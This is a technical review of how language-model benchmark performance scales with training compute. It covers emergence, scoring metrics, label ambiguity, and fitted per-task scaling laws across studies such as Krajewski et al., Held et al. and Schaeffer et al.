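Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) found in *Scale Efficiently* that pretraining loss often doesn't predict which of two models will be better after fine-tuning. They pretrained and fine-tuned more than 200 versions of T5, the encoder-decoder model from the translation experiments. The versions had 5 million to 30 billion parameters and varied in shape, meaning the number and width of their layers. Pretraining loss depended strongly on size and hardly at all on shape, as Kaplan's group had reported. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes RTE, most of the correlation between size and performance disappeared.

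In one pair, the model with the better perplexity had 12 very wide layers in each half, and the other had 32 narrower ones. The deeper model scored higher on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, 79.9 to 76.5. Tay and colleagues' point is about models of similar size, which developers usually have to choose between. They don't dispute that a huge model will beat a tiny one whatever its shape. The scores are averages over several tasks, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from inference. But they do show that a curve for fine-tuned accuracy can be extrapolated only if the models keep the same shape or change shape by a fixed rule.

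### Emergence, and a second task that rises late

GPT-3's results on ANLI fit a pattern that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized, in which accuracy stays near chance up to some amount of compute and then rises well above chance. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't have predicted it.

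One of their examples is Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. In one item, an "outfitter" provides everything for a safari in the first sentence and sells walking boots in the second. The official answer is that the meanings differ, though a reader could easily disagree.

GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 examples in the prompt. It reached 55.3% on the development set, but the 350-million-parameter version scored 55.0% there, so scale doesn't explain the difference. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more compute, also failed to beat chance with one example. Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 weak at several tasks that involve comparing two sentences, and suggested that its left-to-right design might be responsible. Google's later model PaLM, which has the same basic design, 540 billion parameters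 and about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, did clearly better than chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that a flat curve is weak evidence that more scale won't help.

Fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6% on WiC with less than a four-thousandth of PaLM's compute. So only the ability to do the task from a prompt emerged at PaLM's scale, and a threshold measured with prompts shouldn't be read as the difficulty of the task itself. Wei's group also caution that the threshold can move with better training data or other changes to the training recipe.

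ANLI exposes a weakness in the definition. Whether smaller models "lack" an ability depends on which sizes researchers trained, how many questions they tested them on, and how they scored the answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure.

### Where the curve has gone since GPT-3

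In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested the Llama 3.1 models and several Mistral models on NLI. They used the base versions, which have had no training after pretraining. With no examples in the prompt, even these models did poorly on most of the datasets. A single example helped a lot, and the benefit levelled off at around ten examples.

The three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest used about 50 times the compute of the smallest. Accuracy rose with model size on almost every dataset. The exception was a test that asks which of two explanations is more plausible, where accuracy had nearly levelled off at about 85% with the 70-billion-parameter model. The best scores were between 80% and 90% on the easier datasets but no higher than 70% on round 3 of ANLI.

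Madaan's group also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them during training with four examples per prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens (about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, using C = 6ND) and overtook a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion (about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP). The 8-billion-parameter model was still at chance on MNLI after 2 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10^22 FLOP), although Meta's own model of that size, which trained for longer, did much better.

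GPT-3's accuracy on ANLI rose above chance somewhere between 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is consistent with these figures. In both cases, prompted inference seems to rise above chance at around 10^23 FLOP, and a smaller model can reach that point by training for longer. The agreement is loose, since the data, prompts and some of the test sets differed, but it suggests that total compute predicts when accuracy rises above chance better than model size alone does.

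Madaan and colleagues also measured how consistently scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means every checkpoint beat the one before and 0 means no trend. For accuracy on MNLI, consistency was 0.77 for the larger model and 0.34 for the smaller. Replacing accuracy with the loss on the correct answer raised the smaller model's figure to 0.51, but on ANLI the same change lowered the larger model's from 0.67 to 0.47.

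Developers have largely stopped reporting NLI scores, so the curve is hard to extend to the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Madaan's group found that, among the papers announcing major language models, only GPT-3's included any. Researchers still use the datasets for small models, as in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026), which includes the second round of ANLI. The 70% comes from 2024 base models answering without written reasoning, so it shouldn't be taken as a limit for current systems. According to OpenCodePapers, a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, prompted to explain its answers, had reached 74.8% on round 3 by 2023.

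*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues more pessimistically that models remain well short of people at inference across varied subjects. However, it relies on older evidence: a 2019 finding that BERT's accuracy falls sharply on inferences unlike those in its fine-tuning data, and tests of Llama 2, which came out in 2023. The BERT result is still a reason for caution about the fine-tuned curve, which can partly reflect how well a model has learned patterns specific to one dataset.

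### People disagree about the answers

A benchmark can stop being useful while the top scores are still well below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) cites Akhtar and colleagues, who define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the top scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when there is no gap and 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error. The large differences between Llama models show that MNLI could still separate models of different sizes in 2024, but not how much higher an excellent model could score.

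Madaan's group examined 40 MNLI questions that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model had answered wrongly, and found that all 40 were open to interpretation to some degree. The group also compared the official labels with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people answered each question. In one case, 31 of the 100 had chosen the same answer as the model, although it was marked wrong. In another, the model agreed with the majority and the official label did not. Some of the model's answers that matched the official label also went against the majority.

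Disagreement about labels lowers the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach. If 69% of people would choose one label for a question and 31% another, and the official label is the majority vote of five people, the official label will be the less popular one about 18% of the time. If a third of the questions were like this and the rest were clear, a model that always gave the most popular answer would score about 94%. It could score higher only by learning the quirks of the labelling. A power law for error with no floor, like the one Ivgi's group fitted, must therefore eventually predict too little error.

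One alternative is to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. If people split 69 to 31 between two answers, a good model should give those answers probabilities of about 69% and 31%. Madaan's group found that models came closer to the human spread as they got larger and as training progressed. Even the best models were still much further from it than two groups of people are from each other, so models can still improve on this measure on questions where their accuracy has almost no room to rise.

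## How far apart are the curves of different tasks under one training recipe?

The curves for translation and natural-language inference come mostly from different models, trained on different data and tested in different ways, so some of the difference between the curves could come from the recipe rather than the task. Mixing recipes can also hide the effect of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to results that Epoch AI, a research group, collected for models from many developers. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, clearly rose with training compute. Scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems showed no such pattern, perhaps because developers differ so much in how they train models for mathematics.

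When all models share a training recipe, mathematics can gain the most from compute. In experiments at Apple, raising training compute from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP raised scores by about 30 percentage points on school mathematics problems but only about 5 on a set of Python problems. The gains on ten other tasks fell in between.

### One formula for twelve tasks

The Apple experiments are from *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They consisted of 130 training runs, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% computer code and 10% worked mathematics. The main comparison used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla's ratio, so that only compute varied.

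They began by correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

Q = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Q is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For five of the tasks, the chance level is the average score of ten tiny models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, the tiny models averaged 29%, so assuming a chance level of 25% would have overstated every model's skill by a few points.

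A plain power law in compute doesn't fit Q, because it would have to flatten from the start, while the measured curves for several tasks steepen before they flatten. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a power law to the logarithm of Q instead:

−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each task, and the logarithm is natural. The left-hand side is 0 for a perfect score, 0.69 for a Q of 50% and 2.3 for a Q of 10%. Multiplying compute by ten divides the left-hand side by 10^α, whatever the starting point.

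Suppose two tasks both score 50%, one with an exponent of 0.2 and the other with 0.4. Ten times the compute divides 0.69 by 1.58 on the first task, which gives 0.44 and a score of about 65%. On the second task it divides 0.69 by 2.51, which gives 0.28 and a score of about 76%. The first task would need a hundred times the compute to reach 76%. With a tenth of the compute, the first task would score 33% and the second 18%. The task that gains more from scale therefore scores lower at the smallest budget, and a ranking of the two tasks made there would be wrong at the largest.

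On a logarithmic compute axis, the formula gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest where Q is 37%. Changing α stretches the curve along the axis, and changing A slides it. Under this law, the curves for different tasks can therefore differ in slope and starting point but not in basic shape.

The table shows how much the curves differ by task, and its last two columns give Q on the fitted curves. The headings for the constants in the Apple paper's appendix can't be right, since they would make α as high as 18.6. Treating the appendix's two columns as e^−α and log A reproduces the accuracies in the rest of the paper, and the exponents in the table depend on that correction.

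| Task | What it tests | Exponent α | Q at 10^21 FLOP | Q at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.37 | 16% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.29 | 54% | 73% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.27 | 84% | 91% |
| Winogrande | Working out what a word refers to | 0.23 | 24% | 43% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.21 | 22% | 39% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.19 | 20% | 35% |
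| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.18 | 51% | 64% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.18 | 64% | 75% |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 0.18 | 20% | 34% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.15 | 48% | 60% |
| LBPP | Harder Python programming | 0.14 | 4% | 9% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 0.13 | 12% | 21% |

The largest exponent is nearly three times the smallest, and the difference in compute is much larger. Raising Q from 25% to 50% halves −log Q, which takes about 6 times the compute on GSM8K and about 210 times on WebQS, if the law holds that far.

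The GSM8K and HumanEval curves cross, as those of the invented tasks do. At 10^21 FLOP the models are slightly better at Python than at school mathematics, but at 10^22 they are clearly better at mathematics. The curves for the two sets of ARC science questions have almost the same exponent, but the harder set, ARC-Challenge, needs about a hundred times as much compute as ARC-Easy to reach any given Q. Anyone who established this with a few small models could predict much of the ARC-Challenge curve from the ARC-Easy one.

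A task's type doesn't help much in predicting its exponent. WebQS and TriviaQA both test recall of facts, but their exponents are 0.13 and 0.21. The two Python tests have closer exponents but very different starting points.

### Predicting the larger models

Krajewski and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested the law by predicting models with up to 6.7 times more training compute than any they had used in the fit. For comparison they made the same predictions with a more flexible formula from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). A broken neural scaling law joins several power laws end to end, with a smooth or sharp bend at each join. It can begin with a flat stretch for models that are still guessing, and Caballero and colleagues found that a small number of bends is often enough. The Apple group used one bend:

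Q = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here d is the compute at which the curve bends, f sets how gradual the bend is, and c₁ is the change in slope. The formula has six constants to fit, compared with two in the simple law.

| Task | Simple law, error in points | Simple law, relative error | Broken law, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 9.67% | 13.90% |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 3.74% | 2.15% |
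| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.55% | 0.49% |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 1.64% | 4.93% |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 6.17% | 10.13% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.30% | 2.86% |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 2.37% | 7.00% |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 3.45% | 0.58% |
| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.11% | 8.29% |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 1.86% | 1.06% |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 13.43% | 6.70% |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 7.28% | 1.46% |
| Average | 2.0 | 4.72% | 4.96% |

An average error of two points is good for a formula with two constants, but the relative errors make some tasks look harder to predict than they are. LBPP has the highest relative error, at 13.43%, because the models solved only about 11% of its problems, so an error of 1.5 points is a large share of the score. SciQ has one of the lowest, but accuracy on its fitted curve rises by less than 3 points between the largest budget in the fit and the largest overall, so even a forecast of no change would have done fairly well.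 GSM8K's average error of 5.6 points is the most informative in the table, because accuracy rises by about 23 points over the same range and a good forecast required the law.

Each formula does better on six tasks, so the two are closer than the averages suggest. With its extra constants, the broken law levels off at an impossible 152% accuracy on GSM8K, and for every task its fitted bend lies beyond the largest model trained in the experiment. The bend therefore makes the formula more flexible, but it isn't evidence that progress on these tasks changes pace at a particular scale. The simple law was also generally steadier when Krajewski's group changed which models went into the fit.

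The simple law makes no allowance for ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so Krajewski's group tried adding a ceiling:

−log Q = A/C^α + E

The highest possible Q is then e^−E. The fit gave ceilings of 90% for PIQA, 91% for HellaSwag and 95% for LAMBADA, and the relative error on PIQA fell from 1.86% to 0.30%. It also gave a ceiling of 51% for WebQS, which Krajewski's group thinks is unlikely to be right. The models used in the WebQS fit were all far from a perfect score. If the PIQA ceiling is real, bad questions explain some of PIQA's low exponent, because fitting a curve that flattens near 90% with a formula whose ceiling is 100% lowers the exponent.

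The errors also depend on the fitting procedure. When the ceiling was added, its fitted value for LBPP was 100%, which left the formula unchanged. The relative error still fell from 13.43% to 6.17%, apparently because the group used a different numerical method to find the constants. Differences of a few per cent between tasks in the table may therefore not mean much.

### A minimum amount of compute

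Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, except on LBPP, where they lowered the threshold to 2 points to keep enough models. On the fitted curves, HumanEval scores pass 5% at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, GSM8K at about 3 × 10^20 and LBPP at about 2 × 10^21. HumanEval and LBPP both test Python, yet a set of small models that is adequate for forecasting HumanEval can have about seventy times too little compute for forecasting LBPP.

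The group also looked for the smallest range of models that gives a reliable forecast. They fitted each law to models below a compute cut-off and predicted the models above it, varying the cut-off from 6 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A forecast counted as successful if its relative error was under 10%. The compute needed for a successful forecast differed by task. The simple law generally needed the least, the broken law slightly more, and two-stage prediction much more.

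These results hold only for tasks that the training data covers. When Krajewski's group trained models at 44 compute budgets on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance up to the largest budget, 6 × 10^21 FLOP. With the original data, that much compute would give a GSM8K score of about 39%. Eight other tasks rose more than 10 points above chance, and the same formula fitted them well with new constants. An exponent such as GSM8K's 0.37 therefore depends on both the task and the data mixture. The original mixture was 10% worked mathematics, which probably has a large effect on the GSM8K exponent. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that the exponents may depend on other parts of the recipe, which they did not vary.

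### Parameters or data?

The comparisons so far hold the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. A developer could also spend the same compute on a bigger model and less text, or the reverse, and the best choice might not be the same for every task. Krajewski's group extended their law to cover this, using the form of Hoffmann's loss formula without the floor:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and A, B, α and β are new constants for each task. They fitted it to models with 10 to 80 tokens per parameter and tested it on models with 160 tokens per parameter and on all models above 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The average error was 1.8 points, or 6.4% in relative terms.

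Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) studied the best ratio of model size to training tokens directly in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. At each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, they trained models of different sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss plotted against model size forms a U, because small models lack capacity and large ones see too little text. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget. They found this size separately for nine sets of knowledge questions and ten sets of coding problems, measuring the loss on the correct answer. For one of the knowledge sets, they removed the passages from a reading test so that models had to answer from memory.

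Every knowledge dataset did best with more parameters than the standard recommendation, taken from Meta's Llama 3, and every code dataset did best with fewer parameters and more tokens. This hypothesis was formed on about half of the datasets before the others were examined, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise. One code dataset, based on real software repairs, favoured data so strongly at the two smallest compute budgets that the best model size fell outside the range trained.

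The training text contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, and this imbalance might have caused the difference. To test this, Roberts's group varied the share of knowledge from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, but only at the smallest budget. More text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for it. But knowledge questions still needed more parameters in a mixture with 40% knowledge than code did in a mixture with 40% code, and the difference grew as the shares rose. The best sizes for the two skills matched only when the mixture contained about twice as much code as knowledge.

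The standard way to choose a model's size is to minimise the loss on general validation text, but Roberts's results suggest that the best size depends on which text is used. The study compared two collections of web pages and one of source code. As the share of code in the training data increased, the loss rose steadily on both web collections and fell on source code, just as it rose on the knowledge tasks and fell on the code tasks. At the smallest budget, the best model size differed between collections by more than 30%, and by almost 50% with some training mixtures. At the three largest budgets, it still differed by more than 10%.

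Those percentages make the stakes look higher than they are for most developers, because the bottom of the U is quite flat. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model 50% too large at the smallest of these budgets does as well as a model of the right size trained with about 6% less compute. The U could be narrower for a single skill than for general text, but the balance of parameters and data is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between GSM8K and LBPP.

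The Apple results provide a rough check on whether the pattern holds for accuracy as well as loss. At a fixed budget, the extended law gives the highest Q when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. With the published constants and 10^22 FLOP, the best ratio is about 3 tokens per parameter for WebQS and about 100 for LBPP, which agrees with Roberts. But it is about 16 for TriviaQA and 10 for HumanEval, so here the knowledge task has a higher ratio than the code task, the reverse of what Roberts found. The constants in such formulas are hard to estimate, as the problems with Hoffmann's own fit showed, and a ratio of 3 is well outside the range the Apple group trained. Still, Roberts's finding is better supported for the loss on correct answers than for the scores people usually report.

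### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between curves directly in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The Common Pile contains only openly licensed and public-domain material, DCLM consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings.

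If the loss on each of two kinds of text falls as a power law in compute, the ratio of the losses is also a power law:

G(C) = (loss on the text of interest) / (loss on the baseline text) = γ·C^Δβ

γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the other one. If Δβ is negative, the text of interest improves faster and catches up. If it is positive, the text falls further behind. Held and colleagues interpreted Δβ only when they could be confident of its sign.

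They first applied this to MMLU, a 57-subject exam, with science and mathematics as the baseline. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.56 on the baseline subjects and from 3.16 to 1.61 on the humanities. The humanities loss therefore went from 29% above the baseline to 3% above it. These figures imply exponents of about 0.10 for the baseline and 0.15 for the humanities, so Δβ is about −0.05.

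By Held's measure, the humanities gap also narrowed on the other two collections, from 29% to under 5% on the Common Pile but only from 21% to 12% on DCLM, so the training text affected how quickly the gap narrowed. The social sciences and the remaining subjects, which include health and business, ended within 5% of the baseline on all three collections.

Held and colleagues conclude that the subjects converge towards similar performance. This describes the range they measured, but a power law with a negative Δβ implies that the gap would reverse after closing. If the Nemotron-CC trends continued, the humanities would overtake science and mathematics after about another doubling of compute and then pull away. The experiments don't show whether the curves would cross or merge. Even the largest budget was less than half of what the smallest version of GPT-3 used, so either could still happen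 at larger budgets.

As models grow, the gap between subjects can narrow in loss but widen in accuracy. Wei and colleagues compared the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models with their 7-billion-parameter versions on MMLU, and found that accuracy rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Held found the same ordering of improvement, but here science and mathematics ended up with lower accuracy than the other subjects because the smaller models had been close to guessing overall.

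How predictably MMLU appears to scale depends partly on how researchers present and score the questions. When Held's group scored models on the letter of the right answer, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss, although the best model reached 82.0% accuracy. When they scored models on the text of the answer without listing the options, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy dropped to 57.7%. They chose to list the options and score the letter together with the text, in which case compute explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%. Two groups could therefore test the same models on the same questions and disagree about whether the task scales predictably.

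Single subjects are less regular than the four broad groups. Among Apple's models, accuracy in sociology accounted for 99% of the variation in overall MMLU accuracy, but accuracy in college chemistry accounted for only 40%. This is probably because many of the models were still scoring near chance on the chemistry questions.

Held's second comparison used written English from ten places, with American English as the baseline. The loss fell for every variety, but the gaps with American English changed in different directions. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap for Canadian English shrank by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the training collection. Singapore's hardly changed, Nigeria's grew by 0.3 to 0.8 points and Sri Lanka's grew by 0.5 to 0.9. These changes were small compared with that for the humanities on Nemotron-CC, where the gap shrank by about 8 points per tenfold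 increase. Even so, among models trained on DCLM, Canadian English started behind Sri Lankan English and overtook it at 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), but the number of speakers did not clearly predict the initial gaps. A single small model would therefore have been a poor guide to which varieties would benefit most from further scaling.

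## Why do the curves differ?

The curves differ partly because of how researchers score each task and partly because of what models have learned at a given amount of compute. A plot of scores can't separate the two, since either can produce a curve that stays flat and then rises steeply. If the flat stretch disappears when researchers rescore the same answers another way, the scoring probably caused it.

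### All-or-nothing scoring of long answers

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, an answer is correct only if every step is right, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Wrong steps in ten, on average | Ten-step problems solved | Hundred-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | under 0.001% |
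| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of ten-step problems solved triples, but the share of hundred-step problems solved stays near zero. Two tasks that draw on the same skill can therefore start to improve at very different amounts of compute just because one needs longer answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this arithmetic explains many reported cases of emergence, in which scores stay at chance level and then jump. They had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the answers by exact match, the ability to produce correct four- and five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they instead counted how many corrections the same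 answers needed, performance improved smoothly with size. A test of 100 questions can't distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand attempts from one that is never right. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match.

They then looked at BIG-bench, where at most 5 of the 39 metrics produced anything like emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the cases that Jason Wei, lead author of the best-known paper on emergence, had labelled by hand. This percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because these are also two of the most common ways to score a task. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, instead of multiple-choice accuracy, the jumps disappeared. They could also create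 jumps by changing the metric. A small network that recognises handwritten digits improved smoothly with size, but improved abruptly when they gave it credit only for labelling a whole set of digits correctly.

Although BLEU gives partial credit, it also fell steeply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token rose slightly. This may partly explain why the smallest Qwen3 models scored almost nothing when translating into Burmese.

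The paper is more cautious than its title. It claims only that some of the reported jumps appear to be mirages, and it acknowledges that errors on neighbouring tokens aren't really independent. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. A smoother metric also doesn't help someone who needs a correct sum, since a sum with one wrong digit is no use to them. Answer length can't explain why GPT-3 stayed at chance on ANLI for so long, because each answer there is a single label.

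### Probability on the wrong options

On a multiple-choice question, accuracy depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Here is how an invented four-option question might look to a small model and a larger one:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option, among all possible continuations | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Its logarithm | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 |
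| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Result | correct | incorrect |

The larger model gives the right option twice as much probability, 40% instead of 20%, but still gets the question wrong because one of the wrong options gained even more. If the other 60% had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would have had 20% and the model would have answered correctly.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much each of these steps weakens the link with compute. Using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the score on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right option. Turning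 logarithms back into probabilities doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. Dividing by the total probability of the available options, which gives the right option's share, cut the 90% to about 40%, and converting that share to right or wrong cut it further. Converting the share to a Brier score instead of to right or wrong also weakened the correlations slightly, so using a smooth metric doesn't recover the correlation lost in the comparison with wrong options.

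The last step exaggerates the problem somewhat. If a question switches cleanly from wrong to right as compute grows, the correlation can't exceed 0.87, because a score with only two values can't match a full ranking. If only the tenth of models with the most compute get it right, the limit is 0.52, even though compute still predicts the result perfectly. The drop from 90% to 40% is more convincing because both scores are continuous.

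The probability models give to wrong options usually rises with compute too, presumably because models learn what kind of answer fits the question. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel this out. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if it moves a wrong option above or below the right one. Forecasting accuracy well would therefore require forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's group leave open whether that is feasible.

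One possible reading of GPT-3's results on natural-language inference is that the model learned which labels were allowed but not how to choose between them. A model that has learned only that the answer must be one of three labels will give each a probability of about a third. Its loss on the right label is then much lower than that of a model that hasn't learned the format, but its accuracy is still at chance.

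### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of compute. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size.

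Eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. They covered trivia, plausible continuations, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, in English and Chinese. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

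Du's group then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). Before the threshold, the models were becoming less confident in their guesses but no better at choosing. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement in Brier score could have a similar cause.

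All-or-nothing scoring therefore accounts well for GPT-3's arithmetic, where the individual digits were improving all along. It doesn't account for the MMLU threshold, because an MMLU answer is one letter and the probability of the right letter wasn't rising. It might account for the GSM8K curve, since GSM8K problems take several steps and only the final answer counts, but Du and colleagues didn't try a continuous metric on it.

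It is less clear why exam questions should need a lower loss than reading comprehension. Du's group suggest that exam questions are harder. RACE and MMLU are both multiple-choice, but RACE supplies the article that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires the model to know the answer already. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. If the number of training tokens is fixed, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor. It falls below a threshold η when

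N > N₀·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

If the exponent is 0.35, close to the one in the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a task whose threshold is half as far above the floor needs about seven times as many parameters. Training on more tokens lowers the floor, which reduces the number of parameters needed. This fits the finding that a smaller model can rise above chance on inference if it trains for longer. The figure of 2.2 is of little use elsewhere, because losses measured with different training text or tokenizers aren't comparable.

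The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. One kind that remains is between training runs that differ only in their random seed. These runs can split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it, and an average over many of them then looks gradual.

### Easy and hard questions in one benchmark

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and a smooth average can be made up of many sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws on this idea. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th quantum on the list is useful for a share of tokens

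p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so that the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count N. The remaining loss comes from the quanta the model lacks, and their shares add up to a total proportional to N^−α, which is a power law. For data, suppose a model needs to see a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. The number of quanta learned from D tokens is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

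Their first test was an artificial task made of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The network learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. The overall loss still fell smoothly as a power law, so the mechanism works when subtask frequencies are distributed this way.

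Whether language has that structure is much less certain. Michaud's group followed individual tokens through Pythia, a family of open models. On a few tokens, the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it dropped at several. They interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many quanta, though they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicts 1.08 from Pythia's losses. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a weak test that many other values would have passed.

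The theory also wrongly implies that the data exponent must be smaller than the parameter exponent. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan measured 0.095. The error is far larger for translation, where the theory predicts a data exponent of about 0.10 to 0.12 and Gordon measured 0.35 to 0.43. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the quanta model predicts the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

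Even as a rough picture, it helps explain why tasks have differently shaped curves. A task that depends on quanta scattered along the list improves gradually, while one that depends on a single quantum, or on several close together, jumps. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions need quantum 100 and the other half need quantum 10,000. With Pythia's exponent, quantum 10,000 is useful about 150 times less often than quantum 100. The score would rise to one half, stay there until models had a hundred times as many parameters, and then rise again.

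Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for a mixture of this kind in real benchmarks. They tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by how well models below the emergence threshold answered them. On the hardest questions, performance first fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the same point that overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

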